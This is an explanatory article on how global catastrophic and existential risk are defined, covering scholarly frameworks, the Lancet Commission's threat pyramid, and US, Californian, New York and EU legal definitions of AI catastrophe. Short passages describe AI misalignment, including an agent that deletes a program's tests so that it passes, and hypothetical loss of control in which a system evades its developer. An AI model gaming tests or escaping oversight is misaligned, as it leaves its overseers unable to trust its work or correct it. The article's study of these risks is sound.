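# Global catastrophic risk and how AI could enable, worsen or directly cause it

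## What a global catastrophic risk is

A global catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event that seriously harms human well-being across the world. Familiar examples are pandemics, nuclear war, very large volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts, and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is now commonly listed with them. Researchers study these risks as a group partly because many of them cause harm in the same ways, and partly because governments must divide limited money and attention among them.

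The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Cirkovic gave the standard definition in their introduction to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection of essays by experts on particular dangers. They define it as a risk that might inflict "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale", and acknowledge that they use the term loosely. They would count an influenza pandemic that kills ten million people but not a major earthquake that kills ten thousand, and they leave the range in between vague because they see no need yet for an exact line.

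A catastrophe doesn't have to affect every part of the world to count as global. The pandemic would still count if some region escaped it entirely, and their list of past catastrophes includes the Taiping Rebellion and the famine of the Great Leap Forward, both within China. Those two seem to be included mainly because of their size. A catastrophe doesn't have to be unprecedented either, since the list also includes the Black Death and both world wars. It doesn't even have to be deadly, since ten trillion dollars of economic loss would qualify, and worldwide tyranny is another candidate.

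Bostrom and Cirkovic argue that global catastrophic risks can be studied as one subject because they share mechanisms, though they acknowledge the objection that the category is too broad. An asteroid impact, a giant eruption and a nuclear war would each fill the atmosphere with soot or fine particles and cool the climate, so learning how to feed people after one of them teaches us something about the other two. Much of the harm from many kinds of disaster also comes indirectly, through the breakdown of social order. And a government that considers one danger at a time may adopt a precaution that creates a worse danger elsewhere.

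### The risk and the event

The 1918 influenza pandemic was a catastrophe, and the chance of another like it is a risk. The distinction matters because people can agree on how bad an event would be but disagree about whether it will happen.

Risk is usually calculated as probability multiplied by magnitude, the formula the risk researcher Seth Baum (2009) gives in a review of the 2008 book. Global catastrophic risks are then the risks of the highest magnitude, whatever their probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an event that kills ten million people comes to ten thousand expected deaths, the same as an earthquake that is certain to kill ten thousand but is too small to count as a global catastrophe. So a person can think a catastrophe very unlikely and still think it deserves effort. But expected deaths alone don't distinguish between these two cases. Yacov Haimes, a systems engineer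 with a chapter in the book, considers expected value too narrow a basis for decisions and would have decision-makers look separately at the probability of each range of severity.

How researchers estimate the probability of a catastrophe depends heavily on the danger. Astronomers have statistics on asteroids from craters and telescope surveys. Bostrom and Cirkovic saw no rigorous way to estimate the probability of a serious terrorist attack with a biological weapon within a decade, or of a global totalitarian regime arising this century. Such estimates rest on analogy, plausibility and judgement. Bostrom and Cirkovic include these risks anyway, on the grounds that a study limited to what statisticians can measure would leave out many of the largest dangers.

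They also count risks that may exist only because we don't know enough. They give the example of a cave that might have a lion in it. If the cave is empty, nothing in it can hurt anyone, but a person who can't tell has good reason to stay outside. The possibility of an AI catastrophe is somewhat similar, because we have no record of past cases to count, and an estimate reflects what we know as much as it reflects the state of the world.

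### Existential risk, the most severe part

Bostrom and Cirkovic call a risk existential if it threatens to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or to permanently and drastically reduce its quality of life compared with what was possible. All existential risks are therefore global catastrophic risks, though they make up a minority of them.

They define the boundary with two scales. Scope is the number of people affected, ranging from one person to a local population, most of humanity, and finally all the generations that could come later. Intensity is how badly the event affects them: imperceptibly, endurably or terminally. For example, a stolen car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Global catastrophic risks begin where the scope is global and the harm is at least endurable. Existential risks are at the extreme of both scales, where the harm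 is terminal and also reaches future generations.

An asteroid ten kilometres across belongs in both classes, since it would have a good chance of killing everyone. The 1918 influenza killed at least 20 to 50 million people, more than the First World War, but it belongs only in the larger class because the world recovered.

An existential catastrophe differs from other global catastrophes in that humanity never recovers, and the number of deaths can be a poor guide to whether it will. On one theory, the eruption of Toba in Indonesia about 75,000 years ago cut the human population to roughly 4,000. That may be the worst thing that has ever happened to our species, but it was not an existential catastrophe, because the survivors' descendants went on to spread across the planet. A global dictatorship that nobody could ever remove might be an existential catastrophe even if it killed comparatively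 few people. Writers on the subject call this lock-in, meaning a state of the world that becomes very hard to reverse.

The distinction matters in practice because people normally learn to manage dangers by surviving early accidents. An existential catastrophe allows no second attempt, so protection has to be in place beforehand. How much worse it would be than a catastrophe with survivors depends partly on facts and partly on the moral question of how much weight to give people who might otherwise have lived in the future, which philosophers disagree about.

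They also disagree about the concept itself. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys existing definitions and asks, among other things, whether the loss should be one of humanity's potential or of expected value, meaning the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. A disaster that left a splendid future possible but very unlikely would preserve humanity's potential, in one sense of the word, but eliminate most of the expected value. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) takes the first approach, defining existential risk by the destruction of long-term potential and treating it as a type of catastrophic risk. Policy documents are often less precise. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) gives "catastrophic and existential risks" a single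 definition, so a reader can't always tell from the label whether a warning concerns the end of humanity or a disaster humanity would recover from.

### How a hazard becomes a disaster

A dangerous event does not cause a disaster by itself. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a paper for the United Nations disaster-reduction office, divides disaster risk into three parts. A hazard is a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause harm. Exposure is the situation of the people, buildings and productive assets within the hazard's reach. Vulnerability is the set of physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make those people and assets susceptible to the hazard.

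The hazard from a volcanic eruption of magnitude 7 or more includes both the eruption and its effects on the climate. Such an eruption has an estimated one in six chance of happening per century. It drives gases high into the atmosphere, where they combine with water to form aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight back into space. The surface cools and rainfall declines, most severely in the northern hemisphere, perhaps for a decade or longer.

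The exposure is the farmland under the dimmed sky and everyone who eats its crops. The vulnerability lies largely in how the world stores and distributes food. When Bostrom and Cirkovic wrote in 2008, global grain stocks were about two months' supply, while a super-eruption could shorten growing seasons for several years. Estimates cited by Stauffer and colleagues suggest that between 1 billion and 2.9 billion people would have less to eat in the immediate aftermath.

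Nobody knows how to stop such an eruption, but with enough money and storage we could build a larger grain reserve, and the same eruption would then do less harm. We separate the three parts mainly because a danger that looks hopeless when we consider only the hazard may be quite tractable through one of the other two.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) writes the relationship as

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

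and adds that the multiplication sign merely indicates interaction. Nobody is expected to put numbers in and get deaths out. What the notation does capture is that a severe hazard with almost nothing in its path, or with well-protected people in its path, poses little risk. A longer version divides the result by the ability to cope, and the grain reserve would fit there about as well as under vulnerability, which suggests treating the parts as prompts for thinking and not as measurements. The equation is also compatible with the probability-times-magnitude formula. The likelihood of the eruption supplies most of the probability, and exposure and vulnerability do much to settle the magnitude.

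### Where AI comes in

In 2008 Bostrom and Cirkovic wrote that AI was "not an ongoing or imminent global catastrophic risk". They thought machines with more general intelligence than the human brain could be one of the main challenges to humanity's future, possibly the main one, but saw this as a distant prospect. Three terms describe what has changed since then and what people are worried about.

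A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so today's frontier models will be ordinary before long. The World Internet Conference's definition also includes specialised models and the systems built on them, and it sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power.

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with tools, such as running code. An agent asked to repair a program can open the files, change them, run the tests and try again with relatively little human intervention, whereas a chatbot that explains the repair leaves the user to make it. The World Internet Conference reports that by November 2026 some frontier models and the systems built on them had matched or exceeded human performance in tests of particular kinds of task, and that evaluations showed continuing gains in software engineering.

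Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. A small example is an agent that is supposed to fix a program so that it passes its tests, but deletes the tests instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the chapter on AI in the 2008 book, distinguished two ways for developers to end up with a misaligned system. They may specify a wrong goal that sounds good but turns out badly, or they may choose a good goal and fail to build it into the machine, and neither failure requires malice from people or from the machine.

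AI could contribute to a global catastrophe by enabling people to cause mass harm they could not otherwise cause, by worsening a danger that exists without it, or by directly causing harm that no person intended.

The common example of AI enabling a global catastrophe is a person who uses a model to design a deadlier pathogen than they could without it.

AI could increase the danger of nuclear war. In January 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian weather rocket for an American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin had a few minutes to decide whether to launch a nuclear attack. He correctly concluded that it was a false alarm. AI played no part in that incident, but an AI system that misread such a signal or put pressure on a leader to decide faster would add to the danger.

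The usual example of AI directly causing a global catastrophe is loss of control. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes this in its summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) as a hypothesised situation in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control. If such a system were misaligned and also ran critical infrastructure, its own actions could be the hazard.

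Researchers disagree about how much harm counts as a global catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* gives several million deaths as an example of catastrophic harm, while Stauffer and colleagues set a threshold of 10 per cent of the world's population, which they call arbitrary. An AI-assisted attack that killed five million people would be a catastrophe by the first standard but fall far short of the second.

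They also disagree about which of AI's roles matters most, and the answer affects what to do. Training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons may stop some would-be attackers, but it offers little protection against an AI agent acting on its own aims. Stauffer and colleagues write mostly about how AI could worsen war, pandemics and much else, although they also call it an existential risk in its own right. The World Internet Conference lists loss of control over highly autonomous systems first among its catastrophic and existential risks, but considers crime and misuse, unreliable information and failures in critical systems more pressing for now because they are already doing damage. Its study leaves out military AI, so that ranking does not account for the ways AI might contribute to a war.

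Even the claim that AI could enable a catastrophe, perhaps the easiest of the three to picture, is unsettled. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of the 2026 safety report, notes substantial uncertainty about how much AI's abilities raise the real-world risk from weapons, given the practical barriers to producing them.

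## Where to draw the line: deaths, collapse or lasting loss

Researchers draw the lower boundary of a global catastrophe in three ways. Some set a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, some ask whether civilisation could recover, and some ask whether humanity would permanently lose the future it might have had. These criteria measure different things, so an event can meet one and not another. A pandemic that killed 100 million people and ended within two years would exceed a threshold of ten million deaths, but civilisation would very probably recover. A permanent world dictatorship might deprive humanity of its future while killing hardly anyone.

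### Counting deaths

Bostrom and Cirkovic left open whether a disaster that causes between 10,000 and ten million deaths, or between $10 billion and $10 trillion of damage, counts as a global catastrophe. Baum treated the upper figures as the threshold. That is easier to apply but a little stricter than the original, under which a disaster that killed one million people might still qualify.

Other authors set the threshold as a share of the world's population. Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2016) chose 10 per cent, as did Stauffer and colleagues, and Atkinson (1999) chose 25 per cent. With about 8.3 billion people alive today, 10 per cent is roughly 830 million deaths and 25 per cent is roughly 2.1 billion, which is more than 200 times Baum's threshold.

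All these numerical thresholds are attractive because people who agree on little else can check whether an event meets them. Historians can compare past disasters, forecasters can check their predictions afterwards, and nobody has to say what a good future would look like. A low threshold also gives researchers past cases to study. Bostrom and Cirkovic's list of events with more than ten million deaths includes the An Shi Rebellion in eighth-century China, the famines of British India and the diseases that European colonisers brought to the Americas. There may be no recorded case of a disaster that killed 25 per cent of humanity, so history offers little help in estimating how often one happens.

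Which disasters count depends on whether the threshold is a fixed number of deaths or a share of the population. Ten million people were around 2.5 per cent of humanity in the 1340s and are about 0.12 per cent now, so a fixed number includes proportionally smaller disasters as the population grows. A share also has odd results. The deaths of all of Europe's roughly 745 million people would miss the 10 per cent threshold, because they are 9 per cent of humanity.

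Anyone counting catastrophes by deaths also has to decide what counts as a single event. *The Lancet Commission on improving population health post-COVID-19* (Rutter, Wabnitz and Nambiar, 2026) reports that non-communicable diseases, such as heart disease and cancer, kill more than 43 million people a year. Counting deaths alone, that would be four global catastrophes annually. Bostrom and Cirkovic noted that the number of past catastrophes depends on how one separates and classifies misfortunes and chronic conditions. Forecasting questions usually add a time limit, which helps to exclude slow declines but not heart disease. By a global catastrophe, most people probably mean a sharp rise above the normal death rate.

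A more serious objection is that the number of dead is a poor guide to the world the survivors inherit. Bostrom and Cirkovic's general wording about human well-being would cover a worldwide dictatorship that took power with few deaths, but their figures for deaths and economic losses might not. Two disasters with equal death tolls can also differ greatly if one leaves farms, governments and trade working and the other destroys them.

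### Whether civilisation could recover

Timothy Maher and Seth Baum (2013), and Baum and Itsuki Handoh (2014), define a global catastrophe as an event that exceeds the resilience of global human civilisation, so that civilisation collapses. Resilience here means the ability to take a shock and return to normal working. Baum and Anthony Barrett's (2018) survey of the subject presents this definition alongside those based on numerical thresholds.

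On this view, a shock becomes a catastrophe when the system can no longer return to normal. If the world lost a tenth of one year's harvest, prices would rise and some people would go hungry, but trade and stored grain would make up much of the shortfall until the next harvest. If it lost most of the harvest for several years, governments might ban exports and then lose control of their own territory, and farmers might be unable to get fuel or fertiliser. Each failure would make the others harder to repair. The threshold for catastrophe lies somewhere between these two cases.

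Shahar Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, describe such events by which critical systems they would damage, how the damage would spread across the world, and why people would fail to prevent or limit it. The critical systems range from the human body to ecosystems and the technology and institutions that societies depend on. Analysts can use this scheme to describe both a pandemic and a failure of the world's electricity grids, which start in very different systems, and to look for the point where one failure causes the next.

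The case for drawing the line at collapse is that harm probably increases sharply at that point. After an earthquake, people outside the damaged region send food, engineers and money, but a global collapse would leave no undamaged region to send them. A threshold of 10 per cent has no comparable justification, which may be why Stauffer and colleagues called theirs arbitrary.

Nobody knows how much damage global civilisation can take. Europe lost perhaps a third or more of its people to the Black Death, but its kingdoms, universities and Church survived. Modern supply chains might fail after a much smaller loss of life, or vaccines, fast communication and far greater wealth might help them hold up better. No one has seen a modern global civilisation collapse, so a researcher who adopts this definition often can't tell whether an event meets it until the event is over.

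The definition also excludes some events that most people would call catastrophes. A war that killed 500 million people would not qualify if the surviving states kept working, because civilisation's resilience would have been sufficient. A permanent dictatorship might not qualify either, since a competent tyrant could maintain electricity and food supplies.

This approach differs from definitions of existential risk because the collapse needn't be permanent. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) expects that people would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse, such as one following a global nuclear war, and argues that anyone who disagrees needs to explain why recovery would not occur. A collapse that lasted 500 years would be a global catastrophe under Maher and Baum's definition, but it would not be existential if humanity then recovered fully.

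### Whether humanity loses its potential

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* introduced this standard in 2002. The original definition covered extinction and any other outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. The paper sorted risks into six categories by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). Existential risks were those that were both global and terminal.

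Bostrom and Cirkovic's version of 2008 has more boxes. With an example in each, it looks like this:

| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trans-generational | Loss of one beetle species | Drastic loss of biodiversity | Human extinction |
| Global | Warming of 0.001 °C | The 1918 influenza | Ageing (?) |
| Local | Traffic from one extra car | A recession in one country | Genocide |
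| Personal | Loss of one hair | Theft of a car | A fatal car crash |

The four boxes at the upper right are the global catastrophic risks. Bostrom and Cirkovic put the question mark beside ageing themselves. Ageing kills most people who live long enough, but few would call it an event. They also suggest extending the grid upwards to a cosmic scope, for disasters that destroy the chance of intelligent life elsewhere in the universe. To the right, they would add a "hellish" intensity, for conditions such as permanent slavery that would be worse than death under many theories of value.

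Bostrom revised the grid again in 2012, replacing "terminal" with "crushing" and distinguishing harm to numerous generations from harm to all or almost all of them. Only the latter, which he calls pan-generational, can be existential, so the classification now depends much more on how long the harm lasts. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom had already classed a "Nazi-style Reich" lasting a decade as endurable because humanity could eventually recover, though he recognised that it would be horrible and would destroy many individuals and persecuted peoples. The same regime would be an existential catastrophe if it were global and nobody could ever remove it, a difference that a death count would not capture.

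Extinction is only one of the four classes of existential catastrophe in Bostrom's 2012 paper. In the second, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which Bostrom defines as economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved. In the third, humanity reaches maturity in a form that is dismal and beyond repair. In the fourth, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later ruins them. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) uses a simpler version, defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential through extinction, a collapse without recovery or a dystopia without escape.

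The argument for putting the line here goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the 99 per cent war. Parfit thought the difference between 99 and 100 per cent was very much greater, because survivors could rebuild and all later history would depend on them.

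Bostrom puts numbers on this by supposing that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. That gives 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Reducing the chance of losing all of them by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth 10⁸ (100 million) lives. Bostrom also gives much larger totals that include space settlement and minds running on computers, but the argument doesn't depend on them. It assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts equally whenever it takes place and whether or not the person already exists.

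Someone who accepts the arithmetic may come to treat everything short of permanent loss as minor. In 2002 Bostrom described the worst disasters in history, including the world wars, as "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole, though he acknowledged that they were tragic for the people affected. The wars and the 1918 influenza barely appear on the 2012 paper's graph of world population over the previous century, but total population doesn't measure suffering. If loss of potential were the only standard for catastrophe, Parfit's 99 per cent war wouldn't count as one, provided the survivors recovered. Bostrom and Cirkovic seem to have wanted to avoid this, since they chose the broader category for their book.

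The word "permanent" is also hard to apply, because no one can ever confirm that a loss will last forever. Greaves examines whether we should define an existential catastrophe by how the future actually turns out or by how its prospects look at the time. If we use the actual outcome, people living under a dictatorship can't know whether they are in an existential catastrophe, since somebody might overthrow it in 300 years. If we use the prospects, they can make an estimate, but they have to decide whose probabilities to use, a problem Greaves also discusses.

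Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life rather than as *Homo sapiens*, so our descendants could change greatly without this counting as extinction. If AI systems killed everyone and continued a civilisation of their own, intelligent life from Earth would arguably have survived. Under Bostrom's definition, whether this was an existential catastrophe would then depend on whether that future was desirable, and he says that a successor species would not necessarily have the qualities we value. Under a definition based on the number of human deaths, it would be a catastrophe whatever the AI civilisation was like.

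### Four past disasters

Which historical events count as global catastrophes depends on the definition. The death tolls below are rough, particularly for the Black Death. Its shares are based on a world population of about 400 million, and its highest estimates include very uncertain losses outside Europe.

| | Black Death, 1346–53 | 1918 influenza | Second World War | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
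| Deaths | 25–50 million in Europe; up to 200 million overall | 20–50 million | 70–85 million | 7 million recorded; over 25 million on a higher estimate |
| Share of world population | 6–13%; up to 50% | 1–3% | 3–4% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Ten million deaths | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only on the higher estimate |
| 10% of humanity | Possibly | No | No | No |
| 25% of humanity | Only on high estimates | No | No | No |
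| Collapse of global civilisation | No | No | No | No |
| Permanent loss of potential | No | No | No | No |

Covid-19 shows that even a death threshold can be hard to apply. Rutter and colleagues report an official total of more than 7 million deaths, which is below the ten million mark. But many people died without a test or a recorded diagnosis, and *Halving premature deaths by 2050 is within reach, says Lancet study* (Joi, 2024) describes a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 as one that kills over 25 million. The economic measure strengthens the case for counting Covid-19 as a global catastrophe, since the International Monetary Fund projected more than $10 trillion in lost output.

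The Second World War killed more people than the Black Death did in Europe, but a smaller share of humanity. Of the four events, only the plague plausibly met the 10 per cent threshold. None of them brought down civilisation worldwide or permanently ended humanity's prospects, so researchers who use those standards have no modern example from which to estimate a probability. Researchers who set the threshold at ten million deaths have several examples within living memory or close to it. People who expect the same future may therefore give very different odds of a "global catastrophe" this century because they define the term differently.

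### The Lancet Commission's classification

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a group of 35 people convened by the medical journal *The Lancet*, presented its findings in Berlin on 11 October 2026. Its classification of global threats combines a count of harm with a separate category for extinction. According to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, the commission defines threats as the largest causes of future health loss that policy can still affect. These include diseases, wars and social conditions such as poor education.

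The commission measures health loss in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. The total for a population is

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + years lived with illness or disability, weighted by severity

The weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Someone who dies 30 years early adds 30 DALYs, and someone who lives for ten years with a condition weighted at 0.2 adds two. DALYs improve on a death count by including people who survive a disaster but are badly injured or ill, and by counting the death of a child for more than a death in old age.

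For each threat, the commission modelled a plausible best future and a plausible worst one from 2025 to 2100. It calls the difference between them "amenable" DALYs, the loss that better decisions could prevent. HealthStat.gr's *Αυτές είναι οι μεγαλύτερες απειλές για τη Δημόσια Υγεία*, a Greek news report on the findings, lists the commission's three tests for a catastrophic threat. The threat must be able to cause at least one billion DALYs by 2100, there must be enough data to model it, and governments must have real scope to act.

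The commission equates its threshold of a billion DALYs to two Covid-19 pandemics. Spread over everyone alive today, that is about six weeks of healthy life each. It is also less than half a per cent of the 246 billion DALYs that the commission expects from all disease and injury by 2100 (Dockrill, 2026, *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*). Slow and familiar problems can easily meet a threshold that low relative to the total. At the launch, Natalia Kanem, who co-chairs the commission, called its definition "deliberately inclusive" and said this was why obesity is on the same list as nuclear war (Anderson, 2026, *Is The World Ending?*).

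The commission arranges the threats in a pyramid with four levels, according to its description quoted in Hindustan Times' *Nuclear war, AI-enabled bioweapons could wipe out humanity by 2100*. The top level contains the two threats that could lead to human extinction by 2100: nuclear conflict with the famine that would follow, and the malicious use of AI, including the development of biological weapons. The second level contains 15 major catastrophic threats, including climate change, naturally occurring pandemics, conventional war, smoking and high blood pressure. The bottom two levels contain lesser risks and causes, and the wider range of threats.

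The pyramid ranks malicious AI and nuclear war above obesity because of the worst that could happen, even though the loss the commission expects from each is less than half as large. Obesity has the largest amenable burden, at 23.1 billion DALYs. The Tribune's *Limiting warming to 1.8°C could prevent loss of 1.89 billion years* reports 10.4 billion for malicious AI and 9.35 billion for nuclear conflict, and says preventing nuclear conflict could avert 133 million deaths. The headline figure for climate change is 1.89 billion, the difference between about 1.8 °C and 4.4 °C of warming.

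The figures for AI and nuclear war are probability-weighted averages, so they don't describe an outcome we should expect to see. For example, if governments cut the chance of a war that would kill 2.66 billion people by five percentage points, they would avert 133 million expected deaths, but the war's actual toll would be either 2.66 billion or zero. The obesity figure, by contrast, describes harm that is already occurring and that the commission can project from data.

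The AI figure is much less certain than its decimal place implies. No malicious use of AI has yet caused a global disaster, as CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* points out, so the estimate is theoretical. The commission acknowledges "wide divergence" among the forecasters it relied on. Anderson traces its odds of extinction through AI by 2100 to a 2022 tournament, in which forecasters with strong records gave 0.4 per cent and AI specialists gave 3 per cent. The specialists' estimate is more than seven times higher, and both estimates predate today's frontier models.

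Dockrill reports that the commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes, which could in theory cause extinction, because they are so unlikely this century. Its top level therefore depends on probability as well as severity, unlike a definition based on severity alone. Dockrill says it also left out mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life, because nobody has created any and it is too early to put numbers on the danger. That reasoning is sensible enough, but it is hard to reconcile with the commission's decision to put a number on a global AI catastrophe, which hasn't happened either. The commission may have treated the two differently because AI systems already exist.

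We shouldn't add the 17 figures together or rank them. The commission calculated each burden separately, and one person's heart disease may count towards obesity, smoking, high blood pressure and low income. According to a *Lancet* editorial quoted by CNN, the purpose is to encourage action, not to rank the threats.

The classification includes ordinary mass harm, which can be overlooked under Bostrom's approach, while still marking extinction as a special case. But it has no obvious place for a lasting tyranny, since a dictatorship that maintained good hospitals might cause few DALYs (years of healthy life lost). DALYs also understate how bad extinction would be, at least for those who share Parfit's view, because people who are never born have no healthy years to lose.

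### Whose values the definition contains

Whether those unborn people should count is a moral question, and Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the leading definitions of existential risk rest on answers to such questions that have had too little scrutiny. They say the dominant framework, which they call the "techno-utopian approach", draws on transhumanism, which favours using technology to transform human beings; total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest sum of well-being; and a strong form of longtermism, which gives overriding importance to the far future. They object that few people hold this combination of views, and that those who do are not representative of the humanity they are trying to protect.

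Their best evidence is Bostrom's class of permanent stagnation. People everywhere might settle into a peaceful, comfortable society, choose not to develop technology much further, and live that way until the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Bostrom's definition counts this as an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction, because humanity never reaches technological maturity. He adds that permanently ruling out the transformation of human biology may itself be an existential catastrophe. Many people wouldn't consider either outcome a catastrophe, and some would prefer them.

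Cremer and Kemp also worry that if the potential at stake is astronomically large, almost any measure to protect it can appear justified, including dangerous ones. They recommend separating the study of how extinction or global catastrophe could happen from the ethical study of which futures are good, and involving a wider range of people in deciding what to do.

Bostrom's paper, written earlier, contains part of a reply. In it, he acknowledges that how serious a risk is, and even whether something is a risk at all, depends on a standard of evaluation. He presents his assumptions about the value of lives as simplifications that others could relax. He also says that extinction would count as an existential catastrophe even if it were relatively benign on some theories of value. So the extinction part of the definition doesn't depend on a utilitarian calculation, although the stagnation part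 clearly depends on a view about what humanity ought to become.

Ord responds to moral disagreement by defining potential as the range of futures that remain open to humanity, and leaving the choice among them to later generations. He also argues that people can care about existential risk without accepting utilitarianism, because of obligations to those alive now or to past generations whose work we inherited. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley (2023) argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, applied to people alive today, would justify much more government spending to prevent catastrophes. These arguments weaken the claim that only longtermists have reason to worry, but they don't settle what belongs in the definition, because we still need some view of which open futures are worth having before we can call losing them a catastrophe.

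The simpler definitions also depend on value judgements, though less contentious ones. A death count treats every death equally and ignores any harm that doesn't kill. A DALY requires somebody to decide how much worse a year with blindness or depression is than a year in full health, and disability advocates have long objected to the results. Cremer and Kemp's separation works well for extinction and mass death, because almost every moral tradition regards both as terrible and researchers can study their causes without agreeing on why. It works much less well for a permanent dictatorship, because classifying that as a catastrophe requires a view of how people should be able to live, and anyone who wants it on the list has to defend that view.

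## How laws and AI companies define catastrophe

Lawmakers and AI companies have mostly avoided that argument by describing harms that an official or an engineer could recognise, such as a certain number of deaths. Their thresholds are far lower than those scholars use. California's AI safety law sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and a threshold of 10 per cent of humanity is more than 16 million times higher.

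### American laws

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 comes closest to the scholars' usage. It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", but gives no number of deaths. It limits existential risk to human extinction, leaving out the permanent dictatorship that Bostrom and Ord would include. Its listed examples are severe global pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and deliberate or accidental threats from emerging technologies. The definitions don't name AI, though it presumably counts as an emerging technology, and an event can qualify without AI having played any part.

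Congress could leave the definition vague because the Act mainly requires officials to study and plan, and nobody faces a fine based on whether an event meets the definition. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency must assess the risks with other departments, and report to Congress within a year and then every ten years. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, carried out the first assessment for them and published it in 2024. It covered six hazards, including AI.

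California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, places duties on companies, so its wording had to be tighter. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or more than $1 billion of property is damaged or lost. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

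- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve both the casualty figure and at least one of the three kinds of conduct. A model that escaped its developer's control but had no prospect of doing harm on that scale would not pose a catastrophic risk. *California's SB 53*, a summary by the policy group Future of Privacy Forum, instead lists the casualty figure and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives.

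California's law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which presumably rules out most military uses. It also excludes information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A model that repeats a textbook therefore poses no catastrophic risk under the law, even if a reader uses the information to kill thousands of people.

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and release summaries of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. Developers must also tell the state about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident puts somebody in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell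 an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The version that the governor signed in December 2025 used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. It also had a stricter causal test, requiring the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. An amendment adopted California's threshold of more than 50 people and its term "catastrophic risk", according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

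### Systemic risk in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates "systemic risk" and does not set a minimum number of deaths. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a "significant impact on the Union market", either because the model is widely used or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through products and services that other companies build on the model. The Act presumes a model is capable enough to pose such risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

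This definition covers harms that SB 53 leaves out. If thousands of employers used the same model to screen job applicants and it discriminated against one group, the harm to fundamental rights might be systemic even if no one was injured.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories with the most capable models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and the harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. A model contributes to the weapons risk if it significantly lowers the barriers for malicious people or significantly increases the damage they could do. Each company sets and must justify its own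 criteria for acceptable risk, so two signatories could accept different levels of risk.

### The companies' own thresholds

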